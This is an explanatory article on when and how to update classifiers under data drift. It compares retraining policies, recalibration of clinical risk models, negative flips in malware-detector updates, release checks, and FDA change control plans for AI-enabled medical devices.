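A company may have money or staff for only a few retrains, and each new version takes time to reach customers. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies under both constraints in 3,933 simulated runs. The runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases and real streams of 50,000 cases from records of network attacks and loan defaults. Drift began halfway through each stream, either suddenly, gradually or as a repeated switch between two patterns.

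Each of the three policies could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One spread its retrains evenly over the stream. Another retrained when the error rate over recent cases passed a limit. The third used ADWIN, a drift detector that compares the error rates in two parts of a recent window and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. The old model stayed in use while the new one was being prepared, for 11 to 520 cases in the main tests and up to 2,050 in others.

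Dasari ran every policy on two versions of a linear classifier. One changed only when it was retrained, and the other also adjusted its weights slightly after every case. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began.

| Data and model | Fixed schedule | Error limit | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network attacks, frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
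| Loan defaults, frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |
| Artificial, adjusted after every case | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Network attacks, adjusted after every case | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults, adjusted after every case | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Retraining didn't usefully improve the model that adjusted after every case, and on loan defaults, retraining on a fixed schedule did slightly worse than not retraining. Each retrain replaced what the model had learned from the whole stream with a fit to a small recent sample. A malware company could rarely adjust its model after every case, because the experiment supplied each correct label immediately. Dasari also compared the policies only on cases after the drift, so the results don't show whether constant adjustment made the model forget older cases.

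For the frozen model, the fixed schedule had the highest average on all three datasets. On the artificial data, its advantage depended on the kind of drift.

| Policy, frozen model | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Repeated switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

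The schedule's lead was statistically significant for sudden and gradual drift. The error limit's lead under repeated switches was not.

The error-limit policy usually failed because it retrained too early. When new models were ready quickly, it used an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. Slower retraining raised its accuracy after sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it could not start another retrain while one was in progress and so had some left when the drift came. ADWIN, by contrast, retrained too little under gradual drift. It used only 30% of its retrains because the error rate rose too smoothly to set off many alarms.

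Delays can also disrupt a fixed schedule. If a team plans to retrain every 500 cases, but 520 arrive in the time it takes to train and release a model, it misses every second retrain. The team can avoid this by checking that its interval is longer than the time it needs for training and release.

The test put the error-limit policy at a disadvantage. On the artificial data, the limit was 27%, the normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy averaged errors over 200 cases. Such an average varies by about three percentage points by chance, so a window would exceed the limit about one time in seven without any drift. Better settings would have prevented many of the early retrains. The test also capped the number of retrains, so false alarms could leave the policy unable to respond later. A company that can pay for an extra retrain in an emergency would lose only money on a false alarm.

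Without such a cap, alarms can save money. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) describes a pipeline that combines several measures of drift and error into one score and retrains the model when the score passes a threshold. Across seven anomaly-detection datasets, the pipeline retrained 1.4 times on average, compared with three times for a fixed schedule, and its cloud-computing cost was a third lower. Average accuracy was 75% with either method and 69% without retraining. However, accuracy is a weak measure for some of these datasets, because in one of them only 0.2% of cases were anomalies.

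An alarm based on the inputs alone can mislead. Dasari considered a dataset of card payments in which 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, but rejected it because the shift did not consistently make a fraud detector less accurate. Only 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent, which made the error rate so erratic that ADWIN used all its retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

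Hospitals have long dealt with models whose risk estimates go out of date. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed models that predict kidney damage in hospital patients. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the team built them from the records of US veterans admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, so the models ranked patients about as well as before. But the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

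This is a loss of calibration, meaning that predicted rates match actual rates less closely, and it can become severe. The same paper describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001, its average predicted death rate for British and Irish patients was 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%.

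A hospital can often correct this without retraining. Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output:

new log-odds = c + d · (old log-odds),

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The simplest version fixes d at 1 and estimates only c. If the right correction is to halve the odds, a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 11% (1 to 8). The order of the patients stays the same, and a few hundred recent cases may be enough to estimate one number.

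Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, show that a larger update can do worse than a smaller one. They started with a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant, built on 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009. They updated it in different ways from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next group of patients using the Brier score, where lower is better.

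| Update | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate c every quarter | 0.605 | 0.113 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.118 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest two years | 0.602 | 0.113 |
| Refit every two years on the latest two years | 0.601 | 0.114 |

Refitting the model every quarter on new patients alone gave no better a Brier score than leaving it unchanged, and it ranked patients less well. Each quarter had about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers, so much of each new model was noise. Frequent refitting did no harm when it used two years of data, so the small samples caused the problem rather than the frequency.

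No hospital could have followed the quarterly schedule exactly as tested. It takes a year to learn whether a patient survived for a year, but Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on each quarter's outcomes before testing it on the next quarter's patients. With a realistic delay, every kind of update would have relied on older data.

A statistical test can help to choose how much of the model to update. Vergouwe (2017) describes one that compares the original model with three alternatives: changing only c, changing both c and d, and refitting the whole model. It selects refitting only when there is strong evidence that the predictors' effects have changed. In 24 quarterly checks of the transplant model, the test selected no change 12 times, recalibration seven times and refitting five times. When the test used only one quarter's patients, the resulting AUROC was 0.575, still worse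 than with simple recalibration. Adding the previous quarter's patients raised the AUROC to 0.601.

Other clinical studies also favour small updates:

- *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a simulation study, describes later work by Davis's team on kidney damage after a heart procedure. Over six years, a system that monitored the model retrained it once and recalibrated it twice, and its predictions were better calibrated than those of a model retrained every year.
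- *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used an alarm for COVID-19 patients. The system checked calibration after every 500 patients and updated the model when the average gap between predicted and actual risk passed three percentage points. Changing c alone worked almost as well as changing both numbers.
- In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating made calibration slightly worse in simulations where the rate of deaths stayed constant. When the rate changed, the model without updates became steadily less well calibrated.

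Recalibration suits label shift, where only the frequency of the condition changes. For a detector that only flags cases above a threshold, changing c has the same effect as moving the threshold. Moving the threshold can't separate a new malware family from harmless files if the detector gives both the same scores. Retraining is then necessary, and the lesson from the transplant study is to include enough old examples.

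### Negative flips

An update that improves every average can still misclassify cases that the old version classified correctly. These cases are called negative flips, and cases that only the new version classifies correctly are called positive flips. Ghiani and colleagues point out that the change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so accuracy can rise even when the new version makes many new mistakes.

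Suppose a company tests two versions of a malware detector on 10,000 files.

| | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 860 | 8,790 |
| Only the new version right (positive flips) | 50 | 120 |
| Only the old version right (negative flips) | 40 | 30 |
| Both versions wrong | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Accuracy rises from 97.2% to 98.2% and the detection rate from 90% to 91%, while the false positive rate falls from 2% to 1%. Yet the new version misses 40 malicious files that the old one caught. Antivirus products also store exact signatures of known malware, so they may still block those 40 files. But a signature can fail if an attacker changes the file slightly, and the new version would then miss the threat too.

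The flips also help show whether a difference between the versions is due to chance. The chance variation in the difference between positive and negative flips is about the square root of their sum. For malicious files that is √90, or about 9.5, so the net gain of 10 detections could easily be chance. For harmless files the net gain is 90 and the chance variation is about 12, so the new version almost certainly raises fewer false alarms.

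Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips on two Android datasets. The first, ELSA, has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the second, called *TESSERACT*, has apps from 2014 to 2018. After each three-month update, they compared the new version with the previous one on past and current test apps. The table gives averages for a small neural network.

| Update | Malware caught, ELSA | Malware flips, ELSA | Malware caught, TESSERACT | Malware flips, TESSERACT |
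|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| New data only, with a penalty for flips | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| All data so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

Methods that limit forgetting did not reliably prevent flips. On ELSA, EWC had a flip rate of 3.38%, slightly higher than the rate from training on new data with no protection, while distillation reduced it to 1.48%. The rate also varied by model, exceeding 6% for some linear detectors and reaching 7.1% for a deeper network that read the apps' code.

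Harmless apps flipped less often than malicious ones, at 0.48% for updates on new data alone. But ELSA has nine harmless apps for every malicious one, so more harmless apps flipped in total.

The penalty in the table is a form of distillation called positive-congruent training, which puts 1.5 times as much weight on examples that the old version classified correctly. On ELSA it removed two thirds of the flips with almost no drawback, but on TESSERACT it lowered the detection rate by more than three points. One likely reason is that the penalty still gives some weight to matching the old version's mistakes.

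Where the company had kept all its data, training on all of it did better still, with a higher detection rate on both datasets and the fewest flips on one. That training used a warm start, meaning the network began with the previous version's weights. A network trained from random weights might produce more flips, because two networks that fit the same examples can still disagree about others.

### Checks before and after release

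A company can find flips only by running both versions on the same cases, so it needs a fixed test set. This set should contain the threats that matter most and the harmless programs that customers use every day. It gradually stops resembling current files, and developers who keep adjusting models to do well on it will overestimate their progress. The company therefore also needs a current test set of files newer than anything in the training data. If the new version does better on the current set but worse on the fixed one, the company can check which old cases the model now gets wrong and decide whether they still matter.

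The developers need to reset the threshold before this comparison, because otherwise many flips may only reflect a general rise or fall in the scores. To allow a false positive rate of 1%, they run the new version on, say, 10,000 recent harmless files that it did not train on, and set the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. A much lower rate requires far more files. At 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 files would score above the threshold, and chance could easily make that 7 or 13.

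The next step is to run the new version on live inputs without acting on its answers. In a two-class task, analysts can find out which version is better by labeling only the files on which the two disagree. In the example above, they would label 240 files instead of 10,000. Labeling the other 9,760 would help measure each version's overall accuracy, but not the difference between them.

Some problems appear only after release, so the company should keep the old version ready to return to service. To restore it, the developers need its weights, its threshold, the software that turns files into features and, for a matching classifier, the earlier state of the database. Releasing the new version first to a small share of customers limits the damage from a bad update. Deciding beforehand what would trigger a return to the old version, such as a doubling of the alarm rate, helps because nobody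 will have reliable labels for the first days' files. Going back also restores the old version's errors, including its failure to recognise the newest threats.

### Updating medical software within agreed limits

In medicine, the maker of a detector may also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, a company normally has to resubmit an authorised medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to it. That would make frequent retraining impractical, so a 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

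A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks.

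The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission for each one. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need its own submission.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release each new version to hospitals if it detects at least 90% of cases and wrongly flags at most 5% of healthy patients on a test set that the developers never train on. The company couldn't release a version that detects only 88% of cases, even if it does better on images from the new scanners. The plan wouldn't cover adding the ability to detect tumours.

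Limits on averages would not stop an update like the one in the malware example, which improved both error rates but still missed 40 known threats. A maker could guard against this by adding a limit on negative flips to the protocol. For example, the protocol could allow a new version to miss at most 1% of the collapsed lungs that the previous version found.
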